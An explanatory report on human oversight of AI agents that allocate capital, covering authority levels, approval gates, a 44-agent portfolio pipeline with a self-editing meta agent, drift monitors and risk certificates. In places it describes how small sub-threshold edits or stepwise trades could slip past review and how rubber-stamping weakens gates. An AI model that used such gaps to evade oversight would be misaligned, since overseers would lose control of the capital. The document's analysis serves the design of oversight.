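# Human Oversight of AI Agents That Allocate Capital: Who Supplies the Domain Knowledge and Who Approves the Decision

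## Capital allocation decisions and the points where humans can control them

A capital allocation decision divides money among competing uses. Pension fund trustees make one when they decide how much of the fund to hold in equities (shares in companies) and how much in bonds (tradable loans to governments and companies). A bank makes one when it lends to one applicant and turns down another. A company's board makes one when it divides the annual budget between, for example, a new factory and a software project. The people deciding have to rely on estimates of return and loss that may take years to prove right or wrong.

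AI agents now take part in capital allocation decisions. An agent is, roughly, a system that runs on a language model and uses tools such as databases or trading interfaces to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. When an agent is involved in an allocation, we need to ask where the knowledge behind the decision comes from and who has the power to approve or stop it. Different parties can supply the knowledge and hold that power. An agent might do all the analysis for a portfolio without being able to place any orders, or place every order for a portfolio designed entirely by people.

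### The conventional chain

Institutions split an allocation among several people, partly for expertise and partly so that nobody can commit the money alone. In a pension fund, the board acts first, on behalf of the people who own the money. It decides what the fund has to pay for and how much loss it can bear, and records this in a written policy. This is usually an investment policy statement (IPS), which sets objectives, permitted assets and risk limits. Some designers now also use the IPS as a control on agents. Analysts study the markets and supply forecasts and options. A portfolio manager, or an investment committee when the sum is large, weighs the options and chooses. Risk staff, who work separately from the people who choose investments, measure the resulting exposures, compare them with the policy, and can delay a decision that breaches it. Finally, traders turn the decision into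 orders, pick the time and the market, and report the prices they got.

Lending and corporate budgeting follow much the same chain of decisions, but the job titles differ. A bank's board approves a credit policy, a loan officer prepares the file, a credit committee decides on larger loans, risk staff check the bank's total exposure, and an operations team releases the money. In a company, the divisions write proposals, the finance department tests the projected cash flows, and the board or an executive committee chooses among them.

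*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes investing as a series of conversions, from information to a signal, then to positions, orders and a return after costs, and points out that a gain at one stage can be lost at the next. A sound forecast makes a poor investment if the position is too large or the trading costs exceed the expected gain. The handovers between stages also matter for control, because at each one someone with different information can review the decision before it goes further.

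Agents can remove those handovers. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that earlier financial software mostly automated a single step, typically prediction or order execution, whereas agents may take part in the whole workflow. An agent that gathers the data, forms a view, sizes the position and sends the order in one run has no handovers unless its designers add them. CFA Institute's *Design Beats Luck* (2025), an opinion article by academics and practitioners, divides the investment process into five stages (idea generation, assessment, decision, execution and monitoring) and identifies uses for agents in each. It proposes that decision rights should stay proportional to interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how an agent reached its output, but it reports no test of this principle. One author runs a firm that sells decision software to investors.

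### How much an agent may do

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps toward a goal that a user sets. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A research agent may have great freedom to plan its own work but be unable to move money because it has no access to the order system.

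*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four levels of authority in finance. The examples below are Han's. To rebalance a portfolio is to trade it back toward its target weights.

| Domain | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth management | Surface information | Recommend an allocation | Execute an approved rebalance | Rebalance without approval |
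| Credit origination | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price the loan |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute and adapt |

A firm's exposure depends less on which model it uses than on what the agent may do with its output. In Han's example, a credit agent that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the bank lets the same agent deny the loan, the bank must later be able to explain the denial and support an audit of it.

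A person has to agree both when an agent recommends an action and when it acts with approval, but the two differ in how much work is left for people afterward. After a recommendation, someone still has to enter the order and may notice a wrong company code or an extra zero. An agent that acts with approval has already prepared the order and submits it as soon as the person approves.

The autonomous level covers at least two different arrangements. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft whose lead author once headed a US bank regulator, grade agents both by what they do and by who takes over when they cannot continue. Some agents handle a whole task but call for a person when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. For example, a surveillance agent might close low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalate any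 alert that involves a restricted security. Other agents act without approval at the time, while software blocks whatever falls outside their bounds and a person hears about it afterwards. Systems that accept or decline card payments work this way. For agents that call for help, Hsu and colleagues see the risk in the handoff. They also hold that an agent's stated level can be checked against its records. If the approval logs show people accepting by reflex, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its documentation admits.

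Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants, monitoring systems and constrained execution modules. This is a forecast from a conceptual paper, but if it holds, most allocation agents would fall in the middle columns of Han's table, where human approval matters most.

### In, on and over the loop

Human control is commonly described by where a person stands relative to a loop. A person is *in* the loop when the process cannot produce its result without them, as when a bank issues no loan until an officer signs. A person is *on* the loop when the process would finish without them but they can prevent, change or override the result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes this test from a causal taxonomy by Baum and Laux, who hold that the two positions differ in kind, not just in degree. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana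 Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a person *over* the loop and suggest layering the three positions by what is at stake. Someone over the loop sets the goals, limits and permissions and reviews results across many decisions without watching each one, as a board does when it writes the investment policy statement (IPS) and reads a quarterly report.

Sources define these terms differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems that only inform a human decision-maker, and "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. Many of the latter systems would count as on the loop by Baum and Laux's test. A firm that says it keeps a human in the loop could therefore mean that a committee makes every decision or that a supervisor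 occasionally cancels one.

Zhu and Cai propose a better test, under which oversight must consist of "an actual decision right and response window". A decision right means that the person can make a binding refusal, and a response window means that they have time to do so. A risk officer who receives a copy of each order after the trade has neither. One who has only two seconds to cancel an order has the right but not enough time to use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that firms record what overseers detect, how well they intervene and how long they take, because having an approval button doesn't establish any of this.

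### What a gate consists of

A gate is a point that a decision cannot pass until a stated condition holds. Some gates are automatic. In Zhu and Cai's proposed architecture, the component that estimates signals and target positions cannot change the limits, and a separate execution layer checks each order's price, size, leverage and instrument against fixed rules. Other gates require a person's approval. Four things define such a gate: what triggers it, who approves the decision, what evidence the approver sees, and how long the approver has to decide.

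IMDA suggests triggers for human oversight including high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and user-defined thresholds, such as purchases above a certain sum. The Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter, also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes approval before each consequential action, review after the action, and escalation triggers that halt the agent only when a risk signal such as low confidence appears. All three are settings in the software around the model, so an organisation can change them from task to task. Review after the action suits capital allocation badly because only another trade can undo a completed one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending money among the actions that must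 wait for explicit approval.

The approver needs knowledge as well as authority. IMDA asks organisations to ensure overseers have the domain expertise to evaluate what an agent does, and gives the example of people who have an agent write software that they could not assess themselves. Similarly, a committee member who cannot tell whether a forecast of bond returns is plausible has the right to decide but little basis for deciding.

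*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the approver the proposed action, the agent's reasons, what will change and how to undo it. IMDA prefers a short request that makes the risk clear over long logs, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its action. A fluent rationale is therefore weak evidence on its own, and an approver probably learns more from the source data and the result of the limit checks.

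The time allowed for a human response matters most when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three options for that case: asking again, falling back on a safe default, or aborting. IMDA recommends denying the action when human supervisors are unreachable. Denial is usually safe for a payment. It is less clearly safe for a portfolio, because denying a trade can block a bad order but can also leave a fund holding equities while the market falls.

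Guidance also differs on how to interpret a gate's approval history. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests considering automatic approval for types of action that users always approve. IMDA treats a low rate of human overrides as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, which can arise from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. The same log can support either interpretation, so someone has to review the past approvals to see whether they were right.

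### Three kinds of domain knowledge

Domain knowledge is the knowledge of markets, borrowers or businesses that an allocation depends on. It consists of facts, methods and judgement. Facts include a bond's yield, an applicant's income or the price of a machine. Methods turn facts into estimates, for example by valuing a share, scoring a borrower or comparing cash today with cash in ten years. Judgement concerns what the money is for, which risks its owners will accept, and when the usual method does not fit the case.

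Outsiders can check some parts of an allocation decision much more easily than others. A reviewer can compare a fact with its source and test a method against outcomes, although such tests are slow and their results are noisy. Data can't settle whether a fund should give up some return to make next year's pension payments safer; that decision belongs to the board and the people it represents. Exceptions are harder to classify. A scoring method may correctly follow its own rules in marking down an applicant whose income fell for a year, while a loan officer who knows she was on parental leave judges her differently. CFA Institute's article assigns contextual judgement and ethical reasoning to humans, and scale, speed and consistency to agents. This division is reasonable enough, but it assumes what each does well, and that assumption needs evidence.

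### An invented example: moving 5% of a fund

Suppose a fund of 1 billion holds 60% in equities and 40% in bonds. Its investment policy statement (IPS) permits equities between 50% and 70%, and requires the investment committee's approval for any shift above 2% of the fund. A proposal to move 5% of the fund, or 50 million, from equities to bonds would make the split 55 to 45, which is within the permitted range but needs the committee's approval. The move would cost the fund 5 million if equities returned ten percentage points more than bonds over the following year, and save it 5 million if they returned ten points less.

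The employer behind the fund has told the committee that it will pay in an extra 50 million next month, and the committee intends to put that money into bonds. No database the agent can reach contains this information. The bond purchase would bring equities down to about 57% without any sale. For the autonomous case, suppose that the board has waived the 2% rule.

| Authority level | Who knows | Who decides | Who can stop it |
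|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | The agent retrieves yields and prices; analysts supply the methods; the committee knows the objectives and the coming payment | The committee | The risk function, or the traders before they place the orders |
| Recommend | The agent supplies facts and methods and proposes the 5%; the committee knows the objectives and the coming payment | The committee | The risk function, or the traders before they place the orders |
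| Act with approval | The same as for recommend, and the agent also prepares the orders | The committee, at the gate | The committee by refusing, the risk function, or automatic order checks |
| Act autonomously | The agent supplies facts and methods; the board's judgement reaches the decision only through the IPS | The agent, within the limits | Automatic checks beforehand; a risk officer while orders remain unfilled |

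When the agent acts with approval, all four elements of the gate need values. The trigger is a total shift above 2% in a month, since a limit on each trade would let the agent make the same move in five daily steps of 1%. The approver is the committee. Its evidence is the old and new weights, the forecast with its sources, the expected trading cost and the result of the limit checks. If the committee doesn't approve the orders by the close of the next working day, they lapse and the fund stays at 60 to 40. This deadline gives a member who remembers the employer's payment time to raise it.

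The autonomous agent's orders do not go through any such person. They satisfy every limit in the IPS, so the automatic checks let them through. Suppose the agent spreads the trades over several days and a risk officer notices after 30 million has moved. The officer can halt the remaining 20 million, but reversing the first 30 million means selling the bonds and buying back the equities. At an assumed cost of 0.1% per trade, the original trades and their reversal together cost 120,000, plus or minus the effect of price changes in the meantime.

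## Published designs for dividing the work and gating the decision

The autonomous agent in the pension fund example sold equities because nobody had told it about the employer's payment and no limit prevented the sale. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide what knowledge the agents receive and what must happen before a proposal becomes a trade. Several detailed designs have been published. Most include a single worked run or a simulation, so they show how people could divide the work but provide little evidence about whether the resulting decisions are good.

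### A pipeline of 44 agents

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, hand agents all the analysis behind strategic asset allocation, the decision about how much of a fund to hold in each broad class of asset. They describe a system of their own, and all three are co-founders of the same New York firm, Altbridge. People write the IPS and come back in when a memo reaches the board or the investment committee. The September 2026 revision has 44 agents, which work in six steps:

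1. A macro agent scores growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions, and classifies the economy as in expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery.
2. Eighteen asset-class agents each estimate the return and volatility (the typical spread of returns) of one class, such as gold or large US companies, and write a memo defending the estimate.
3. A covariance agent estimates how the classes move together.
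4. Twenty-one construction agents each turn these estimates into a portfolio, using a different method.
5. The construction agents review each other's portfolios and vote on them.
6. A chief investment officer (CIO) agent combines the proposals into one portfolio and writes the board memo.

The remaining two are a risk officer agent and a "meta agent" that revises the others. Scripts fetch the data and do all the calculations, while the language models choose among the results and explain their choices. The agents work from skill files, which are written instructions for specialist tasks with code attached.

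The agent for US growth shares had wide discretion. Six methods gave it expected returns between 3.2% and 13.3%, and its only firm rule was to choose a figure within that range. An automatic blend came to 8.2%, but the agent settled on 6.2%, putting 60% of the weight on methods based on current share prices and only 5% on the historical record. Its skill file included instructions to favour valuation methods late in the economic cycle and when shares cost more than 30 times earnings, and US growth shares stood at about 31 times long-run earnings. Ang and colleagues seem to overstate when they say this caution about expensive shares emerged from the process and was not hard-coded, since whoever wrote the file had supplied a good part of the judgement in advance.

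Before the vote, the risk officer agent, which does not vote, writes a standard report on each portfolio's volatility, possible losses, concentration and compliance with the IPS. Each construction agent reviews two rivals, one with a similar method and one with a different kind, and all 42 reviews are released at once. The agents then rank their top five portfolios, giving them 5 points down to 1, and subtract 2 points from the one they rate lowest. They may not vote for their own. A formula combines the votes with performance measures, and the agents with the five highest-scoring portfolios revise them using the reviews.

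One construction agent, the researcher, looks for methods the others don't use. Another, the "adversarial diversifier", builds the portfolio furthest from the average of the rest, provided it keeps at least 75% of the best available return per unit of risk.

The CIO agent can choose among seven ways of combining the 21 portfolios. Its memo, written for non-technical readers, gives the recommended weights, the reasons, the dissenting views, the risks to watch and a statement of compliance with the IPS. It should also explain what would make the recommendation invalid. The trustees or committee can challenge the memo before they approve it. In Han's terms the agents recommend, but they do far more of the work than that word usually implies.

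### The investment policy statement as a control on agents

Institutional investors already need an investment policy statement (IPS), and Ang and colleagues argue that it can constrain agents as it does human managers. Every agent in the pipeline reads it. Their example IPS lists 18 permitted asset classes, sets objectives, and limits tracking error, which measures how far the portfolio's returns are likely to stray from those of a benchmark of 60% equities and 40% bonds.

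The agents may never breach the terms that are hard constraints. They may miss those that are soft targets if doing so better serves the fund's overriding objective and the memo reports and justifies the miss. The table compares the terms with the portfolio the agents produced in March 2026. The drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| IPS term | Status | Requirement | March 2026 portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
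| Asset universe | Hard | 18 listed classes | Within the list |
| Tracking error | Hard | At most 6% | 2.41% |
| Return | Soft | 3 to 4 points above inflation | 6.87% expected, with inflation at 2.4% |
| Volatility | Soft | 8% to 12% | 7.54% |
| Drawdown | Soft | At most 25% | 25.6%, simulated over 1996–2026 |

In this example, the limit on how far the agents may stray from the benchmark is hard, but they may exceed the limit on losses if they explain why. Some boards would want the reverse, and they could have it, because in this design the IPS sets the degree of autonomy. A tighter tracking-error limit or a minimum holding in some asset class leaves the agents less room. Amending the IPS therefore also changes what the agents may do, and a board that relaxes a limit for investment reasons may give away more authority than it meant to.

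Ang and colleagues make the risk officer agent responsible for enforcing the hard constraints and forbid the CIO agent to breach them. Zhu and Cai's architecture puts the final check in separate software that the decision-making component cannot change. Separate software looks safer for a rule as simple as "tracking error must not exceed 6%", because comparing two numbers needs no judgement. The March run didn't test how well the agents would enforce that limit, because the portfolio came nowhere near it.

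### What happened in the March 2026 run

The macro agent classified the economy as late in its cycle, with weak growth and a risk of rising inflation after an oil shock. The agents' final portfolio was 44.9% equities, 41.7% bonds and 8.1% cash, with the rest in property funds, gold and commodities.

The portfolio missed two soft targets in opposite directions. Its volatility of 7.54% was below the 8–12% band, which indicates too little risk, while its simulated drawdown of 25.6% exceeded the 25% limit, which indicates too much. If a committee had told the agents to add risk until volatility reached 8%, the drawdown would probably have been worse. The risk officer agent flagged the low volatility, and the CIO agent accepted it without adding riskier assets. Under the design, both misses go to the committee through the board memo. It is sensible to refer this decision to people because the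 agents can calculate both figures, but which target to favor depends on how much the fund's owners mind a large loss.

The vote had little influence on how the money was allocated. Maximum diversification came first with 96 points out of 100, yet its portfolio received only 3.1% of the weight in the final combination. The largest share, 11.1%, went to weighting assets by market value, which had come nineteenth. Eighteen of the 21 agents ranked the adversarial diversifier last, and it still received 2.7%. The weights differed from the vote because the CIO agent had chosen to favour portfolios close to the average of all 21. Ang and colleagues defend this difference. They argue that the vote screens proposals, forces revisions and brings out dissent, and that the CIO agent then makes a separate decision. In this run, though, all 21 portfolios received some weight, so the vote screened nothing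 out. A committee member who reads that the agents "voted" might reasonably assume that the highest-ranked portfolios received the most money.

None of this is evidence that the system invests well, as the authors say. A second run for the same date might give different numbers. They can't test the system cleanly on past markets because the language models may have learned how those markets turned out. The simulated drawdown was smaller than a 60/40 portfolio's 34.3% mainly because the agents' portfolio held fewer equities.

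### When the agents rewrite themselves

After each rebalancing period, the meta agent compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for the causes of the errors, and edits the other agents' instructions and code. It might, for example, tell the asset-class agents to give valuations more weight when shares are expensive. A person must approve any change above a "materiality threshold", while the system makes smaller changes itself and logs them. The meta agent cannot edit the IPS or the files with instructions for complying with it.

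Closing those files stops the agents from relaxing their own limits, but they can still change how they behave within those limits, where the growth-share agent had ten points of room. Ang and colleagues don't say how they measure materiality. A threshold based on the length of an edit would let through a one-word change that shifts every equity forecast. A threshold based on the resulting portfolio would catch that change, provided that someone reruns the whole pipeline before and after the edit. With either measure, a series of small edits could add up to a large one, like the small daily trades in the pension fund example, unless the threshold is cumulative.

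Feedback is also slow because strategic allocations take years to produce results, and the authors concede that it will take some time to learn whether the edits improve forecasts. A bad edit could stay in place for much of that time.

### The CFA Institute critique

CFA Institute published a critical article with the same main title, *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, on its blog on 27 July 2026. The article concerns an earlier version with about fifty agents, so the September text may not be a reply to it. It is an opinion piece that relies on studies of other multi-agent systems and doesn't test this one. The paper answers some of the article's five criticisms much better than others.

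**Error cascades.** Agents treat the output of earlier agents as fact, so one early misreading can mislead every agent that follows, including all the voters. The paper's design guards against bad arithmetic by using code for the calculations and requiring each agent to produce output in a fixed format. It has less protection against a plausible misjudgement. The macro agent's classification feeds the return estimates, the balance between votes and performance measures, and the CIO agent's choice of how to combine portfolios. If the macro agent wrongly identifies a recession, the reviewers all work from that error. Ang and colleagues suggest replacing it with a team of specialists who reason separately before their views are combined, but this is a possible extension and was not part of the March run.

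**False consensus.** CFA Institute cites research in which reviewing agents tended to endorse what they reviewed, especially when reviewer and author ran on the same model. The paper calls correlated errors the risk most likely to concern a CIO, because 21 apparently different methods could be "a single hidden bet".

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose 21 agents each estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of one agent's, is

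*r* + (1 − *r*)/21.

If the 21 agents' errors are independent (*r* = 0), averaging leaves about 0.05 of a single agent's error variance. If *r* = 0.8, it leaves 0.81, so the 21 agents reduce error only about as much as 1.2 independent ones would. The 0.8 is illustrative, and the paper reports no measured value.

The authors respond that the construction methods use different mathematics and so won't all fail in the same way. That is fair for the calculations, but they acknowledge that the risk lies in the steps that rely on a language model's judgment, such as choosing a return estimate, reviewing a rival or combining the results. They propose using a different company's model for each family of methods but report no run that does so. The adversarial diversifier helps only a little, because it chooses different weights but uses the same return and risk estimates as the other methods. The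 score of 96 out of 100 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the method is the best or that the one underlying model is biased toward it.

Small changes to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour disproportionately, a problem known as prompt drift. CFA Institute expects the danger to be greatest in a crisis, when the meta agent is under the most pressure to adapt and has the noisiest data. The paper's safeguards are the approval threshold, the change log and the closed files. These are real controls, but if small edits can have large effects, the edits below the threshold, which no person sees, could still be harmful.

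**Auditability.** The critique's concern is that people may be unable to explain a decision, or attribute it to a responsible party, when dozens of agents debate it and another keeps revising their instructions. The paper's response is strongest here. Every agent writes down its reasons, and the authors record the model versions, prompts, settings and random assignment of reviewers. They also accept that nobody can reproduce a recommendation exactly once the model's provider has retired that model.

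**Market stress.** According to CFA Institute, portfolios built with language models have done well in calm markets and worse in volatile ones, and a system that learns from its past errors has little to learn from before an unprecedented crisis. The paper has no real answer to this, though the memo lists events that should bring people back for a review before the next scheduled one. Tests on 2008 or 2020 can't show how the agents would have behaved because, as the paper acknowledges, the models' training data may include what happened. Only live results that cover a period of market stress can settle the question.

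The critique concludes that the human overseer "cannot yet take a purely passive safeguard role", and the paper doesn't really contradict this. It warns that a committee might rubber-stamp the memo, and suggests requiring members to record a response to each flagged deviation. It doesn't specify a deadline for those responses or what the fund should do if the committee fails to answer, both of which a human gate needs.

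### Keeping enough evidence to check a decision later

The problem with audits applies to any agent that allocates money, and Han has given it a name and a definition. The Verifiability Gap is the shortfall between the verification that an agent's authority calls for and the verification that the surviving records allow. For a single decision,

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

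An agent with more authority requires more verification, as the credit agent did when it could deny loans. The verification available depends on whether the records faithfully explain why the agent acted and whether someone could reconstruct the process that led to the decision. A bank might have a faithful explanation of a refusal but no copy of the model that produced it, or it might be able to rerun the whole process without learning why it led to a refusal. A bank could also meet both conditions and still have made the wrong decision.

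In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal.

Chains of agents make this worse. Suppose one agent retrieves an applicant's data, a second summarises the risk and a third decides. If the summary leaves out a source of income, the third agent can give a reasonable explanation of its decision without mentioning the omission. Han shows formally that later agents cannot recover information about the case that earlier ones have lost. The retained records must therefore contain at least as much information as the final decision leaves uncertain about the steps behind it. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee success, since a bank can store enormous logs of the wrong things. The 44-agent pipeline has at least four handoffs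 between the macro agent's classification and the board memo, which is a good argument for its extensive record-keeping.

An institution can close the gap in three ways. It can reduce the agent's authority, for instance by requiring human approval for large loans. It can keep better records of each step, which it can do on its own. Or it can preserve the exact model, data and settings for a later rerun, which is often impossible when another company runs the model. Han also wants institutions to reauthorise an agent whenever its model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. The self-modification gate in the 44-agent design covers changes that the meta agent makes but not updates by the model's supplier, although the paper describing that design recommends fixing the model version for each review cycle.

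### Governing an agent in layers

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) focuses more on whether the agent still matches the version its owners approved than on who signs off a particular decision. Its main example is a hedge fund strategy that trades on news, retrains every month and depends on another company's language model.

They say existing controls fail for such systems in four ways, although the discussion has six headings. Validators assume that a model will behave the same way until the next check, but a retrained model may not. Value at risk, a standard estimate of the losses to expect in bad conditions, also assumes fixed decision logic. Automatic trading rules check whether an order is allowed but can't detect the system's objective. A written policy has no effect on software that doesn't consult it. Safeguards tuned on ordinary inputs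 may fail against inputs designed to defeat them. Finally, components that each work as specified can produce a bad result together.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose four layers of control. The policy layer covers what the institution intends. An agent trained to maximise a score will pursue whatever raises it, so they want people to review, approve and version the scoring formula like any other risk policy. Their example is an agent that blocks suspected fraud. If letting a fraud through costs 1 and blocking an honest customer costs 0.1, the agent minimises expected cost by blocking any payment with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent (0.1 divided by 1.1). If the bank decides that blocking an honest customer costs 0.5, the threshold rises to 33%, even though the agent is no better or worse at spotting fraud. The choice of costs is a value judgement, and they want someone outside the team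 responsible for the accuracy figures to approve it. A lender faces the same kind of trade-off between making bad loans and wrongly refusing borrowers.

The engineering layer watches the agent at work, using a statistic that needs no access to the model. Consider an agent that makes smaller trades when trading is expensive. Its "regret" is what it would lose, by its own objective, if it had to act on the average cost and ignore the actual one. Aldridge and Krawciw show that

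0 ≤ regret ≤ −Cov(cost, decision),

and that regret is exactly half the upper bound when decisions respond to costs in a straight line. The minus sign is there because the agent trades less when costs go up. Anyone who can see the costs and the trades can calculate the bound. If it moves well away from the level measured when the firm approved the agent, the agent has started to respond to costs differently.

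In a test on artificial data, the simulated agent became six times as sensitive to costs after 300 of 500 periods. It never breached its position limit, so the automatic rules would not have caught the change. A monitor with access only to costs and trades raised the alarm after 55 periods. A second monitor, which could also query the agent about what it would have done at other costs, took 7. Neither gave a false alarm in the 100 periods set aside to check for them. After an alarm, the agent goes back to the people who approved its objective.

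This method looks useful for agents that trade daily but much less so for strategic allocation, because seven periods is a week and a half of trading days but nearly two years of quarterly committee meetings. It also assumes that the agent's decisions come from optimising a fixed objective. This may not be true of a language model choosing between valuation methods, although the faster monitor can sometimes detect when the assumption fails.

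Besides the monitor, the engineering layer has a kill switch that stops a trading agent from taking new positions when signals inside the model suggest low confidence. The switch uses these signals because the authors distrust the confidence a language model states in its answer. For the fraud agent, the switch sends the payment to a person, because blocking it automatically would harm honest customers.

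The composition layer deals with suppliers. A firm should know when a supplier changes its model, and should have a contractual right to run tests like the one above. The systemic layer concerns agents at different firms that have learned similar strategies from the same public data and so sell at the same time. In a simulation with two agents, such crowding raised the risk of joint drawdowns from 39.2% to 79.3%. These are correlated errors again, but between firms, where no single risk officer can see them. Real firms can also depend heavily on shared systems. Han found that two underwriting systems handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated decisions each year in a sample of 24 million US mortgage applications, although this does not show that the lenders using them failed together.

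### Mandatory review and dual control

The layered design lets an approved agent work until an alarm sounds. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, propose involving people earlier. In their framework, a central software layer called the control plane checks every action, and an agent cannot complete a high-risk action until a person has reviewed it. An authorised operator can also stop or change any action at any time.

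Above a further threshold, the framework requires dual control: more than one qualified person must approve. In its medical example, an agent recommends a change to a high-risk drug, and the system sends nothing to the pharmacy until a clinician has looked at the evidence and approved the change in writing. If the margin between a helpful and a harmful dose is narrow, a second clinician must also review the case independently and sign. The system records who did what and when.

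Banks have long asked for two signatures on large payments, and the idea carries over easily to investment. How much the second signature adds depends on how independent the two reviewers' errors are. If each reviewer misses 30% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, only 9% will get past both. If both reviewers read the same persuasive memo from an agent, the figure will be closer to 30%. Two committee members can have correlated errors just as two agents can, and one way to reduce them would be to give the second reviewer the source data without the memo.

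Kang and colleagues leave routine cases to fixed rules. In their finance example, no single payment may exceed $500,000, foreign transfers may go only to approved countries, and only certain parts of the system may send money. An agent that asks to pay $2.3 million to an unapproved country breaks all three rules, so the software rejects the request, records it and passes it to a person. The system can also pass on cases that a limit on payment size would miss because it is uncertain about them, for instance when the data look unlike anything it has processed or it has no relevant rule.

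The framework's rule for updates is stricter than the materiality threshold in the 44-agent pipeline. Every change to the system's knowledge must be proposed, validated by experts or software, tested in a simulation, and approved by an authorised reviewer before it takes effect. The old version stays available in case the new one causes problems. This process would catch small edits that have large effects, but a reviewer would have to spend time on every trivial correction. The framework is designed for many industries, and the paper illustrates it with invented cases and reports no trial.

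### A certificate that must hold before capital is deployed

*Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) replaces the human approver with a calculation. Each day, a program trained by reinforcement learning proposes how to divide money among nine US sector funds and cash. A separate language model, which does not choose investments, reads the news and fills in a form with scores for factors such as severity, uncertainty and liquidity problems. Software turns these scores into a set of bad outcomes and blocks any proposal that might lose too much in one of them.

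The certificate has four parts. The vector *m* holds an assumed adverse return for each fund, and is worse when the news is bad. The matrix Σ describes how the funds' returns vary together, based on the previous 252 trading days and widened for the sectors that the news affects. The radius *ρ* determines how far beyond *m* the set of bad outcomes extends, and *l* is the largest acceptable loss. For a portfolio with weights *w* in the nine funds, the worst loss within the set is

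*L*(*w*) = −*w*ᵀ*m* + *ρ* √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*),

and the trade may proceed only if *L*(*w*) ≤ *l*.

For example, suppose the news implies an adverse return of −1% for a single fund, the fund's daily volatility is 1.5%, the radius is 1.7 and the loss budget is 2.5%. A proposal to hold 80% in the fund has a worst-case loss of 0.8 × 1% + 1.7 × 0.8 × 1.5% = 2.84%, which is over the budget, so it fails. The software looks for a permitted portfolio close to the proposal. About 70% in the fund and 30% in cash would pass.

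The radius is where the guarantee comes from. For each past day the method measures how far the actual returns *r* fell from that day's *m*, scaled by Σ:

*e* = √((*r* − *m*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*r* − *m*)).

It sorts the *n* past values and takes the one with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the accepted failure rate. Zarei and colleagues set *α* to 10%, so with 99 past days the radius is the 90th smallest value. If today's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the radius. When that happens, the actual returns lie inside the set, and the portfolio's loss before trading costs cannot exceed *L*(*w*) and therefore cannot exceed *l*. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. It is attractive because it doesn't require returns to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

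The method requires past and present errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This doesn't hold in markets over long periods, because errors are larger in a crash than in a quiet period. The method therefore groups days by type of news, such as liquidity stress or calm, and compares today only with days in the same group during the past two years. Zarei and colleagues describe 90% as a target and accept that grouping doesn't remove the problem. The assumption would still fail in a crash unlike anything in the previous two years, when the certificate would matter most.

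The procedure also weakens the guarantee in other ways. When a group has fewer than 60 days, the method uses all days from the past two years, which mixes calm periods with crises. If the language model returns an invalid form, the system records a neutral day, however alarming the news was. If no portfolio satisfies all the constraints, the software raises the loss budget by up to a factor of two and, as a last resort, moves to a fixed defensive portfolio. The budget formula also includes a term equal to 1.03 times the worst-case loss of yesterday's portfolio, so keeping yesterday's holdings always passes, however bad the news. In principle, the portfolio could become about 3% riskier every day and still pass the gate.

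Even when everything works, 90% coverage leaves about 25 trading days a year outside the guarantee. The certificate does not limit losses on those days, and they can occur close together.

In tests on data from 2019 to 2023, the ungated program exceeded the certified budget on 51 of 1,256 days, while the gated version never did. The gate lowered the average annual return from 12.7% to 11.7%. It was most active when it should be, changing 77.9% of proposals in 2020, the year of the crash, and 1.6% in 2023. The gated version had no breaches by design, because the gate rejects any portfolio over budget, and the count doesn't measure the losses that followed. A portfolio split equally among the nine funds also had no breaches, even without a gate. The test shows that the gate works as designed at a modest cost in returns, but it doesn't show whether the budget was a good guide to danger. The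 language model also dates from 2024, so its training data may have included how the 2020 crash ended.

Nobody has to approve individual trades, but people still make the important decision of how cautious to be. With looser settings, including coverage of 75%, the gate never intervened and the average return was 12.9%, but the portfolio exceeded the stricter budget on 3.3% of days. A risk committee could use these figures to choose between the settings, and a compliance officer could later check any trade against its stored certificate.

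### What each design leaves to a person

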